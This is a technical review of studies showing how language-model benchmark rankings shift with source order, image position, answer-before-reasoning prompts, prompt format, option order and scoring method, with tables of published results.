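In TKFQA a model needs all three sources, but source order may matter differently when two sources give different answers and only one is right. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 802 questions that a model could answer from either a text or a few graph facts alone. They made one of the two sources wrong, warned the model that the sources might conflict, and placed the correct source either first or second. They scored twelve models using F1, which gives partial credit when a model lists both right and wrong answers.

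The order helped some models and hurt others. When the graph was wrong, putting the correct text first raised Qwen3-8B's score by 19.7 points and GPT-4o's by 4.1, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's by 4.2. Zhao and colleagues publish each model's average over the two orders, so adding and subtracting half the difference gives both scores:

| Model | Correct source first | Wrong source first |
|---|---|---|
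| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 | 12.0 |

GPT-4o scores highest of the 12 models in one order, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scores highest in the other. Each beats the other by about four points in the order where it leads, so their averages across the two orders are nearly equal (54.4 and 54.6) and don't show the reversal. Qwen3-8B's score changes by far the most between orders, but it ranks last in both.

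When the text was wrong instead, Qwen3-8B came first in both orders, with an average of 76.2. This suggests that its answers mostly follow the graph, whether or not the graph is right. For this model, which source is wrong matters far more than their order.

### Shuffled testimony

Premises are another input that evaluators can rearrange without changing the correct answer. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses puzzles in which witnesses accuse each other of lying. The model should believe a witness unless a credible witness accuses them of lying. In one puzzle, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Nobody accuses Bob, so the model should believe him and not Alice.

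They built 508 such structures with up to 15 witnesses and wrote five versions of each, for a total of 2,540 puzzles. In the original order, the main witness comes first and accusers follow the witnesses they accuse. A second test used the same puzzles with the statements shuffled.

The correct answer is "yes, believe the witness" in only 225 puzzles, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 91% of the time. For this reason Steging and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of error into account:

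MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, and TN and FN are the same for "no". They multiply the result by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Six models took both tests:

| Model | MCC, original order | MCC, shuffled | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
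| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.73 | 32.25 | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.21 | 32.35 | 51.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.08 | 21.46 | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.09 | 17.54 | 58.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.63 | 19.42 | 46.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.93 | 6.98 | 33.6% | 61.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 24.5 points in the original order and trailed it by 0.10 points after shuffling. That is a large lead to lose, but the two models practically tied after shuffling. The reversal also depends on the measure, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy in both orders. None of the six models reached the 91% that always answering "no" would score.

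To explain GPT-4o's improvement, Steging and colleagues compared its replies to the puzzle about Alice in two orders. With Alice first, GPT-4o worked from top to bottom and mentioned Bob, but based its answer on Dan's statement at the end and wrongly concluded that Alice was truthful. With the statements in the order Dan, Charlie, Bob, Alice, it again worked from top to bottom, but correctly accepted Dan, dismissed Charlie, accepted Bob and rejected Alice. Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to assume that the first statement it reads is true. In the original order that statement always comes from the main witness, which leads to too many "yes" answers.

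The published rates make it possible to count these answers:

| Model and order | Correct "yes" answers (of 225) | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original order | 213 | 1,212 |
| GPT-4o, shuffled | 172 | 570 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original order | 177 | 287 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 79 | 115 |

The counts fit the explanation. Shuffling made both models say "yes" less often. GPT-4o had been saying it far too often, so it avoided 642 errors and lost only 41 correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fewer errors to avoid and lost more than half of its correct "yes" answers. But the account of top-to-bottom reading is based on a few replies by GPT-4o, and the shuffled example happens to reverse the original order, which is especially convenient for this puzzle. A stronger test would change only the position of the main witness.

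### Image first or question first

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, usually receive the image before the question. If the question comes first, the causal mask keeps it from drawing on the image. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two orders on three benchmarks. Accuracy with the image first and then with the question first was:

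| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% → 44.9% | 71.6% → 65.5% | 88.0% → 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% → 45.3% | 67.8% → 60.0% | 84.5% → 69.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6% → 35.5% | 61.8% → 38.2% | 83.6% → 64.5% |

These losses of 6 to 26 points are much larger than anything among the top models on TKFQA, but only one of the nine pairs reversed. On MMStar, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 1.8 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.4 behind. InternVL2-8B lost the most on every benchmark, but it was already last. With the question first, it scored only six points more on MMStar than it did without any image.

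Gupta and Gandelsman read these answers from the models' probabilities, without letting the models reason first. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning lost 7.2 points on MMStar instead of 19.0, and 5.0 on RealWorldQA instead of 6.1.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, made the same comparison with seven open models and 12 benchmarks, using prompts that allowed reasoning. Here are the averages over all 12, alongside the results for one of them, MMBench:

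| Model | All 12, image first | All 12, question first | MMBench, image first | MMBench, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 64.8 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.7 | 62.6 | 85.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.2 | 52.0 | 79.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.3 | 46.0 | 77.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.5 | 47.9 | 75.2 | 73.5 |
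| Gemma-3-4B | 43.2 | 40.7 | 66.1 | 63.2 |

Every model's average score fell, by 2.1 to 6.3 points, but only Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma-3-12B swapped places in the ranking. With one of 21 model pairs reversed, Kendall's tau was 0.90.

Rankings on individual benchmarks were less stable than the ranking by average score. On MMBench, the most extreme of the 12, five of the 21 model pairs reversed (tau = 0.52). Gemma-3-12B lost only 1.7 points and rose from sixth to third, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 15.6 and fell to last. Across all 12 benchmarks, about 10% of pairs reversed, though three benchmarks had no reversals. The leader changed on three others, and each time Qwen2.5-VL-32B overtook the 72B version when the question came first.

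An evaluator can also put the image in the middle of the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, kept the options in a fixed order and tried four image positions with seven open models on six datasets, reading the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Compared with putting the image at the very start, the average results were:

| Position of the image | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy |
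|---|---|---|
| Between instruction and question | 4.2% | +0.1 points |
| Between question and options | 18.5% | −3.4 points |
| At the end | 41.0% | −18.6 points |

Putting the image last lowered scores by an average of 9.7 points for the four Qwen models and 30.5 points for the other three. Because the Qwen models already had the higher average, this mostly widened their lead. But on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday images, the two groups started almost level and their order reversed. With the image first, the Qwen models averaged 86.5% and the other three 87.1%. With the image last, the Qwen models averaged 79.3% and the other three 37.9%.

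## Do rankings change when models must answer before reasoning?

Asking models to answer before reasoning can reverse a ranking by much wider margins than most rearrangements of the inputs do. In the clearest case, one model leads another by 23 points when both reason first and trails it by 28 when both must answer first. TKFQA's two kinds of question change the direction in which a model follows a chain of facts, whereas this comparison keeps the question the same and changes only the order of the reply.

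### Committing to an answer

Most language models are autoregressive: they write their reply one token at a time, from left to right. Write Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer. If the model reasons first, the probability of its reply is

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R),

and if it answers first, the probability is

P(A, R | Q) = P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A).

When the model answers first, its answer depends on the question alone. The model can still do some internal computation before it writes the first token, but it has no written intermediate results to build on. If a later step contradicts the answer, the model cannot go back and change it.

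A masked diffusion model instead starts with a reply made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides, then keeps the predictions with the highest probability and leaves the rest blank. Suppose the reply must begin with the value of (3 + 4) × 5. The model may first fill in "3 + 4 = 7" further down and then use the 7 to fill in 35 on the answer line. The model can therefore use its reasoning to produce the answer even though the answer comes first in the reply.

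### From 23 points ahead to 28 behind

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B is autoregressive, and LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream-7B, which Ok and Lee also tested, is a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one.

The models solved problems from GSM8K, Math500 (competition mathematics) and ReasonOrderQA, a new set of 1,000 problems. Each ReasonOrderQA problem contains about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text with three or four numbers hidden in it, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7". The model must use these numbers to calculate the value of a formula. In the standard order, the model lists the numbers, then reasons, then answers. The answer-first prompt reverses this order.

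| Benchmark | Qwen, reasoning first | LLaDA, reasoning first | Qwen, answer first | LLaDA, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonOrderQA | 91.8% | 69.0% | 29.4% | 57.3% |
| GSM8K | about 90% | about 57% | about 23% | about 55% |
| Math500 | about 37% | about 20% | about 15% | about 20% |

On ReasonOrderQA, Qwen leads LLaDA by 22.8 points when the models reason first and trails it by 27.9 when they must answer first. Each gap is about 13 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so chance cannot explain the reversal. Answering first lowers Qwen's score by 62.4 points and LLaDA's by 11.7. The 50.7-point difference between these losses is the interaction between model and configuration, and it is more than twice Qwen's original lead.

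The GSM8K and Math500 scores are approximate. Qwen's reasoning-first score is its answer-first score plus the reported loss, but Yu and colleagues describe the 67% loss on GSM8K inconsistently. Their summary treats it as a relative drop, which would make Qwen's reasoning-first score about 70%. Their other figures fit a loss in percentage points, which gives about 90%. For example, they report that Qwen's losses on the three benchmarks range from 22% to 67%, and its ReasonOrderQA loss is within that range when measured in percentage points (62.4) but not as a relative drop (68.0%). The ranking on GSM8K reverses on either reading.

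Qwen could write up to 512 tokens and LLaDA only 256, which may have lowered LLaDA's scores when it reasoned first and so widened Qwen's lead in that order. The difference in token limits does not explain why Qwen's score falls sharply when it must answer first.

Dream lost 46 points on GSM8K, 11 on Math500 and 16 on ReasonOrderQA when it had to answer before reasoning, so a diffusion design alone does not prevent such losses. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited a dependence on order from the autoregressive model it was built from, but comparing one model of each kind cannot rule out other differences in training as the cause.

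### Does LLaDA really reason first?

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's small loss to the order in which it fills the blanks. Reasoning tokens are usually easier to predict than the answer, so LLaDA should settle them earlier and have them available when it settles the answer. ReasonOrderQA has four difficulty levels to test this. The table gives LLaDA's results with the answer first, when it filled one token per step over 256 steps:

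| Level | Formula | Share of problems | Accuracy | Average step at which the answer is complete | Step at which LLaDA's predictions list the hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 24% | 99% | 10 | 87 |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 39% | about 55% | 13 | 49 |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 26% | about 35% | 63 | 63 |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 11% | 1% | 203 | 20 |

LLaDA postpones harder answers, but when Yu and colleagues forced it to fill the blanks from left to right, it completed the answer by about step 13 at every difficulty level.

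But the postponement explains only part of LLaDA's advantage. About five in six of its correct answers come from D1 and D2, where it completes the answer within about 13 steps. By then it has filled at most 13 of the 256 positions, and its predictions do not yet list the numbers it needs to add, so it must have found and combined most of them internally. Even at D3, correct answers are complete by about step 30 on average, earlier than wrong ones, so waiting longer does not generally produce better answers.

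The left-to-right test supports the same conclusion, since LLaDA still scored 47.2% with the answer first, compared with Qwen's 29.4%. Filling the blanks in any order therefore accounts for about 10 points of LLaDA's 28-point lead. The other 18 must come from other differences between the models, such as LLaDA's two-way attention or its training. On Math500, LLaDA typically completed the answer between steps 49 and 73, which leaves more steps for reasoning before the answer.

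Yu and colleagues find that the mechanism fails when the answer and the steps leading to it don't clearly differ in difficulty, and when the problem is too hard for the model. At D2, finding the numbers is about as hard as combining them, so LLaDA commits to an answer early and its accuracy barely improves after step 20. At D3, where the multiplication is clearly harder, accuracy rises from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end. D4 is too hard for the model in this order, and it gives one correct answer in 109.

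The mechanism also weakens when the reply is long. When LLaDA had 64 positions to fill instead of 256, the hidden numbers appeared in its predictions within 4 to 11 steps at every level, and accuracy kept rising afterwards. This weakening is a practical problem because LLaDA needs a maximum length fixed in advance, and hard problems need room for long reasoning.

LLaDA's answer-first score also depends on the rule for choosing which blanks to fill. It ranged from 47.2% to 60.0% across the five rules Yu and colleagues tried, and the ranking against Qwen reversed under all five. The most accurate rule favours blanks where the model's first choice of token is far more probable than its second. The rule with the smallest drop in accuracy when the answer came first, 5.9 points, uses the whole probability distribution, but it scored only 60.4% with reasoning first.

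### Agreement between the two orders

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) introduced the use of the two orders as a test, after several models had claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then defended the claim. Xie proposed asking every question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and reporting the share of questions on which the two answers agree. The flip rate for the two orders is one minus this share.

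Xie tested four models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including one with 447 questions about which edit to a film or band name is the funniest. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini led Llama-3.1-70b by 85.0% to 82.3% when the models answered first, but trailed it by 81.7% to 85.9% when they reasoned first. Each lead is less than two standard errors, so this is a much weaker case than ReasonOrderQA.

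On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, Gemini-1.5-flash scored 60.4% with the answer first and 62.2% with the reasoning first, but it gave the same answer in both orders on only 65.8% of the questions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because Xie compared one run of each prompt and did not measure how often answers change when the same order is repeated.

Agreement also tends to rise with accuracy, partly for arithmetic reasons. A model that scores 89% in both orders must answer at least 78% of the questions correctly in both, and two correct answers always agree. A high correlation is therefore not strong evidence that agreement measures something about reasoning.

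Reasoning first did not always help. On TruthfulQA, three of the four models scored higher when they answered first. One question was when to watch out for vampires. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered first, it correctly said that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it went through vampire stories and concluded that the dangerous time is night.

### Some models gain and others lose

Rankings of vision-language models can also depend on whether the models write out their reasoning. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses 1,027 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service examinations. In one task, the model solves the puzzle, and in the other, it identifies the first wrong step in a worked solution with one deliberate error. Five open models did both tasks in two ways, giving only the answer or reasoning first. Like an answer-first prompt, the answer-only prompt makes an autoregressive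 model commit to an answer without written steps, though it asks for no explanation afterwards.

These are the results for finding the error:

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 58.6% | 55.4% | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.8% | 36.1% | −20.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 50.1% | 57.4% | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 20.2% | 34.4% | +14.2 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 18.3% | 39.7% | +21.4 |

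Four of the ten pairs of models reverse, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.2, and the leader changes from Qwen3.5-VL to MiMo-VL. The change of leader is uncertain because MiMo-VL leads by only two points and each score has a margin of error of up to 3.1 points. The reversal between MiMo-VL and Qwen2.5-VL is clearer, since MiMo-VL goes from 6.7 points behind to 21.3 ahead. On the puzzles, two of the ten pairs reverse, but most of the scores are close to 25%, so these reversals are weak evidence of a change in ranking.

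Two of the three models that gained from written reasoning, Kimi-VL-Thinking and MiMo-VL, were trained to reason. This does not fit well with the suggestion by Qian, Wan and Zhao that written reasoning helps models that lack special training for it. They also note that long reasoning sometimes reached the length limit before the model gave a final answer. Part of a loss may therefore reflect missing answers rather than worse reasoning.

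In tasks that depend mainly on seeing, answering first can be better. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a study from the carmaker Li Auto, gave two unmodified models questions about videos and changed only the order of the reply:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer first | Video-R1, reasoning first | Video-R1, answer first |
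|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVU | 61.6% | 63.8% | 59.2% | 63.0% |
| VSI-Bench | 32.4% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| VideoMME | 50.9% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 55.1% |

Both models improved on every benchmark, by 1 to 4 points, and neither overtook the other. Because the two gained similar amounts, most of the change is due to the configuration.

Lin and colleagues also compared three driving models that share a design but differ in how much relevant training they had. Reasoning before choosing a direction raised the weakest model's F1 score from 63.7 to 68.9 and lowered the other two by just over a point each. Their order stayed the same, but the gap between the second and third models shrank from 6.7 points to 0.2. In a second task, path planning, the best two models swapped places. Without reasoning, the model with general driving training had an average error of 1.75 metres, against 1.82 for the more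 specialised one. With reasoning, their errors were 1.87 and 1.83 metres.

The losses may arise partly because a model follows its written reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. When Lin and colleagues replaced the specialised model's reasoning with an unrelated text, its F1 score for choosing a direction fell from 72.1 to 11.8. Written steps help when a problem needs calculation, as in ReasonOrderQA, but they add a chance of error when the model can read the answer off the image.

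### Ranking the reasoning instead of the answer

If accuracy depends so much on the form of the reply, a score for the reasoning itself might give a steadier ranking. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked nine open models on six benchmarks, once by accuracy and once by a reasoning score. It tested them under four conditions: a direct prompt, a prompt with solved examples, and step-by-step reasoning at two temperatures. For the reasoning score, GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 1 to 5 on whether its reasoning was consistent, well connected, useful and factually correct.

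The table shows how well the rankings from different conditions agreed, as an average Spearman correlation, and how many pairs of models reversed:

| Benchmark | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, reasoning score | Reversed pairs, accuracy | Reversed pairs, reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.81 | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| MATH500 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| SVAMP | 0.26 | 0.76 | 38.4% | 19.4% |
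| AQuA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| GPQA | 0.24 | 0.36 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.63 | 0.78 | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.72 | 29.9% | 19.9% |

The nine models form 36 pairs, so changing the condition reversed the order of about eleven pairs when models were ranked by accuracy and about seven when they were ranked by reasoning score. Rankings by reasoning score were more stable on every benchmark except AQuA, where the two rankings were about equally stable. These reversals can't be attributed to reasoning order alone, because the conditions also differ in solved examples and temperature.

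A ranking can be steady without being correct, because a judge that preferred one model's writing style in every condition would also produce steady rankings. GPT-4o-mini's grades were within one point of human grades in 78% of cases, which is only moderate agreement on a five-point scale.

To compute the score the paper is named after, Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 replies per problem, kept the 10% in which the model had given its least certain tokens the highest probabilities, and averaged the reasoning grades of a sample of these. Qwen2.5-7B ranked first by accuracy but seventh by this score, while the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rose from eighth to second. Grading reasoning instead of answers can therefore change a ranking even when the prompts stay the same.

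### Models that reason before they reply

Many current models write a private reasoning trace before the visible reply. An instruction to answer first then applies only to the reply. If T is the private trace, the probability of the whole output is

P(T, A, R | Q) = P(T | Q) × P(A | Q, T) × P(R | Q, T, A).

If a model reasons privately before it replies, its answer can depend on written steps even though the answer comes first in the reply. The instruction to answer first should therefore lower its score much less than it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. A direct test would run the same model in both orders, with private reasoning on and off.

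Li, Shi and Li (2026) provide indirect support in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They gave each model a stored reasoning trace, presented as the model's own private thinking, and asked for a short answer with no visible reasoning. Removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 7.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.0 on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several facts. For two Qwen3 models, the last line of the trace alone was almost as useful as the whole trace. When answering, the models seem mainly to copy out a conclusion they have already reached.

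This reliance on the trace becomes a problem when the evidence changes. Li and colleagues had models write a trace from one version of a document and then answer from another version that supported a different answer. When the trace was in the model's private thinking, every model repeated the outdated conclusion in at least 65.6% of cases. When a new request supplied the trace as ordinary text, followed by the current evidence, the models followed the evidence much more often. Moving the evidence in front of the trace undid much of this improvement on HotpotQA:

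| Model | Follows the evidence, trace before evidence | Follows the evidence, evidence before trace | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.0% | 70.8% | 7.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 74.2% | 37.8% | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% | 28.8% | 31.3 |

The ranking stays the same, but gpt-oss-20b's lead over Gemma4-E4B grows from 3.8 points to 33. The scores measure which source a model follows when the trace and the evidence conflict, not its ordinary accuracy, and each model was scored on its own set of conflicts.

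Reasoning models also do not always reason before answering. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B returned an empty trace for 61.2% of the MuSiQue questions and Qwen3-32B for 38.9%. When the trace is empty, an answer-first instruction makes the model answer before any reasoning, as it does for a model without private reasoning. A single benchmark run can therefore mix answers given with and without prior reasoning, and the share of each cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

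## How far does a multiple-choice leaderboard depend on its set-up?

Changing the prompt format or scoring method on a multiple-choice leaderboard can change which model ranks first and reverse the order of many pairs of models below it, while changing the order of the answer options usually has much less effect. Two studies allow this comparison because each tested one group of models on the same benchmark in many set-ups.

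### Eleven models on MMLU

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 open models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Its standard set-up uses likelihood scoring and compares only the option letters. Alzahrani and colleagues changed one part of this set-up at a time and compared each new ranking with the original. Eleven models make 55 pairs:

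| Change to the set-up | Kendall's tau with the original ranking | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always A | 0.45 | 15 |
| Correct answer always B | 0.53 | 13 |
| Correct answer always C | 0.53 | 13 |
| Correct answer always D | 0.85 | 4 |
| Full option texts compared, options not in the prompt (cloze) | 0.53 | 13 |
| Full option texts compared, options in the prompt (hybrid) | 0.71 | 8 |
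| Letters replaced with $, &, # and @ | 0.60 | 11 |
| Letters replaced with rare characters | 0.64 | 10 |
| Options shuffled | 0.89 | 3 |
| Slightly different wording or unrelated solved examples | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0 to 3 |

Alzahrani and colleagues emphasise Llama2-7b-chat's rise from tenth place to second when the correct answer was always B, which happened because the model tends to choose B. Llama2-7b rose even further when the correct answer was always A, from last place to first, 0.2 points ahead of Yi-34b. No evaluator would put every correct answer in the same position on purpose, although Parupudi's TruthfulQA items had this arrangement by accident. Among the more ordinary changes, the largest move on the full benchmark was Yi-6b's fall from third place to eighth in cloze form.

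Shuffling the options reversed the ranking of only three pairs of models on the full benchmark, but of 12 pairs in a smaller test that Alzahrani and colleagues highlight. That test used only 300 questions, because options such as "all of the above" stop making sense after a shuffle and the team had corrected them by hand in just three subjects. The models scored between 24% and 50% on these questions, with a standard error of almost three points, so many of the 12 reversals may be chance. All 11 models lost accuracy on the full benchmark, and one reason may be that it still contains the uncorrected questions.

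The cloze and hybrid results show why a scoring method can change a ranking. The average score fell from 56.5% to 44.2% when the harness compared full option texts instead of letters (the hybrid form), and stayed there when the prompt no longer listed the options (the cloze form). But without the list, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 22 points to 9, so smaller differences were enough to reverse the order of two models. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid form, which reduces models' preference for particular letters and keeps more of the original ranking than the cloze form does.

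Several changes barely affected the ranking. Removing the subject's name from the instruction or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" reversed the order of at most two pairs of models. Using solved examples from another subject, or examples so easy that they showed only the format, reversed at most three.

Where the evaluation harness puts a single space can change which model leads. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the harness can attach the space that follows to either the prompt or the answer letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices for 15 models on MMLU. With the space attached to the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With it attached to the letter, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. Each lead is less than two standard errors if the scores are independent. The rest of the ranking barely changed, with only one other of the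 105 model pairs switching order.

### Twelve models in 26 configurations

Parupudi's August 2026 study varies several set-up choices together and records every answer. It covers 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 items: 1,000 each from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a short description continues), and 679 from TruthfulQA.

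The 26 configurations vary the prompt format, the option order and the scoring method. Four prompt formats ask for a written answer, each with six option orders, which gives 24 configurations. The other two use likelihood scoring in cloze form, where option order has no effect. Parupudi's reference configuration has plain letters, the original order and written answers. The models always choose the most probable token, so random sampling does not affect the results.

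Four models reach first place in at least one configuration:

| Prompt format | Configurations won | Winner's accuracy | Lead over second place, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, "A." | gemma4-31b 6 | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters, "(A)" | gemma4-31b 6 | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| Longer instruction, letters "A)" | gemma4-31b 4, qwen3-14b 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Digits, "1." | qwen3-14b 6 | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
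| Likelihood, cloze form | llama3.3-70b 1, mixtral-8x7b 1 | 60.5–61.0% | 1 and 3 |

The first places of gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b are mostly secure, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 items. When llama3.3-70b or mixtral-8x7b comes first, it leads by only one or three items out of 3,679, which is practically a tie. Mixtral-8x7b's shared lead under likelihood scoring is still notable, because the model ranks eleventh in the reference configuration. Parupudi counts four possible winners but does not claim that this number would hold on other items, and it falls to three without TruthfulQA.

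When the prompt changes from plain letters to digits, the winner changes from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders. However, the two prompts also differ in their closing words. The letter prompt ends with "Answer with the letter only:", while the digit prompt ends with "Answer (1-4):" and doesn't ask for only a digit. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the closing words.

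The rest of the ranking changes too. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and each of the others averages 0.42, so on average 29% of the 66 model pairs, or about 19, reverse. In the most extreme configuration, tau is −0.09 and 36 pairs reverse. Models with similar scores change places most easily. In the reference configuration, gemma4-12b leads qwen3-14b by three items, but it trails in 21 of the other 25 configurations. In contrast, qwen3-4b, which is 5.2 points behind qwen3-32b, overtakes it only once, and llama3.2-3b never overtakes mixtral-8x7b.

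### Option order does the least damage

To compare the three factors, Parupudi changes one at a time, keeps the other two at their reference settings, and counts the items that a model gets right throughout. The average reference accuracy of the 12 models is 75%, and these shares of all items survive:

| Factor changed | Configurations compared | All 12 models | Four Gemma models and qwen3-32b | Other seven models |
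|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 6 | 60% | 68% | 54% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% | 18% | 41% |
| All three factors | 26 | 11% | 5% | 15% |

On average, about four fifths of the answers that are correct in the reference configuration stay correct in all six option orders, but only about two fifths stay correct under both likelihood prompts. Parupudi concludes that scoring matters most, and adds that the comparison is conservative because scoring has the fewest configurations and so the fewest chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

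That conclusion depends on five models, the four Gemma models and qwen3-32b, for which the change of scoring is by far the most damaging. For the other seven, the average losses from prompt format and scoring are almost the same, and three of them lose more from format. The scoring factor also combines two changes, because the likelihood prompts both hide the options and replace the written answer. Alzahrani and colleagues' hybrid and cloze results suggest that both changes affect rankings.

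The low ranking of option order is more certain. Option order does less damage than prompt format for 11 of the 12 models. The MMLU results agree, since shuffling the options across the full benchmark reversed 3 pairs of models, while new label symbols reversed 10 or 11. Some earlier work reports much larger effects because it measures something different. Megagon's *Order Matters*, for example, reports changes in performance of up to 75% between the most and least favourable order for each question. A leaderboard does not choose orders to help or hurt a particular model, so its scores change far less.

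These percentages measure how many correct answers stay correct, not how many pairs of models swap ranks, but changes in the top model suggest the same conclusion. Reordering the options changes the top model only under the longer instruction, where the two leading models are less than one point apart.

### Where the lowest scores come from

In Parupudi's study, gemma4-31b scores between 31% and 89% on the same items, depending on the configuration. In the 18 configurations with lettered options, it scores between 74% and 89%. All its scores below 74% come from the six configurations with digits and the two that use likelihoods.

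The 31% for gemma4-31b probably comes from likelihood scoring, under which the model ranks only ninth and tenth. With digits in the original option order, it must score at least 41%, because it gets that share of items right in all four written formats. The lowest score of any model, 28.4% for gemma4-12b, comes from likelihood scoring. All four Gemma models have minimums between 28% and 31%, and scores so close to the 25% expected from guessing are poor evidence of what a strong model knows.

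Likelihood scoring does not give every model its lowest score. With it, llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b score about 61% and 60%, so their minimums of 52.0% and 47.6% must come from written answers. The digit prompt probably caused llama3.3-70b's minimum, since the model scored 52.5% in one digit configuration. Digits also lowered the scores of stronger models. In the original option order, qwen3-14b fell from 79.9% with plain letters to 62.7% with digits, and gemma4-31b fell from 88.0% to at most 60.2%.

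Models are unlikely to know so much less when the options are numbered. *Mind the Gap* compared the probabilities of the labels and found that replacing letters with digits changed Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by less than two points. Parupudi's eight-token limit on written replies can cut off an explanation before the digit appears, so a correct choice may count as wrong.

The harness can also record an answer the model never gave. It converts each reply to capitals before looking for a letter, so "It is a gas" counts as answer A. Parupudi chose exact rules to avoid judging whether free text matches an option, and left out a fifth prompt format for the same reason. The published data include the number of unreadable replies for each item, but the analysis does not separate them from wrong answers. Parupudi proposes doing so in future work.

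Other evaluations show how much the rule for extracting answers could matter. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three extraction rules applied to identical Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K problems gave scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that small and medically trained models often ignored the required format, and that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a short answer. Its program therefore accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

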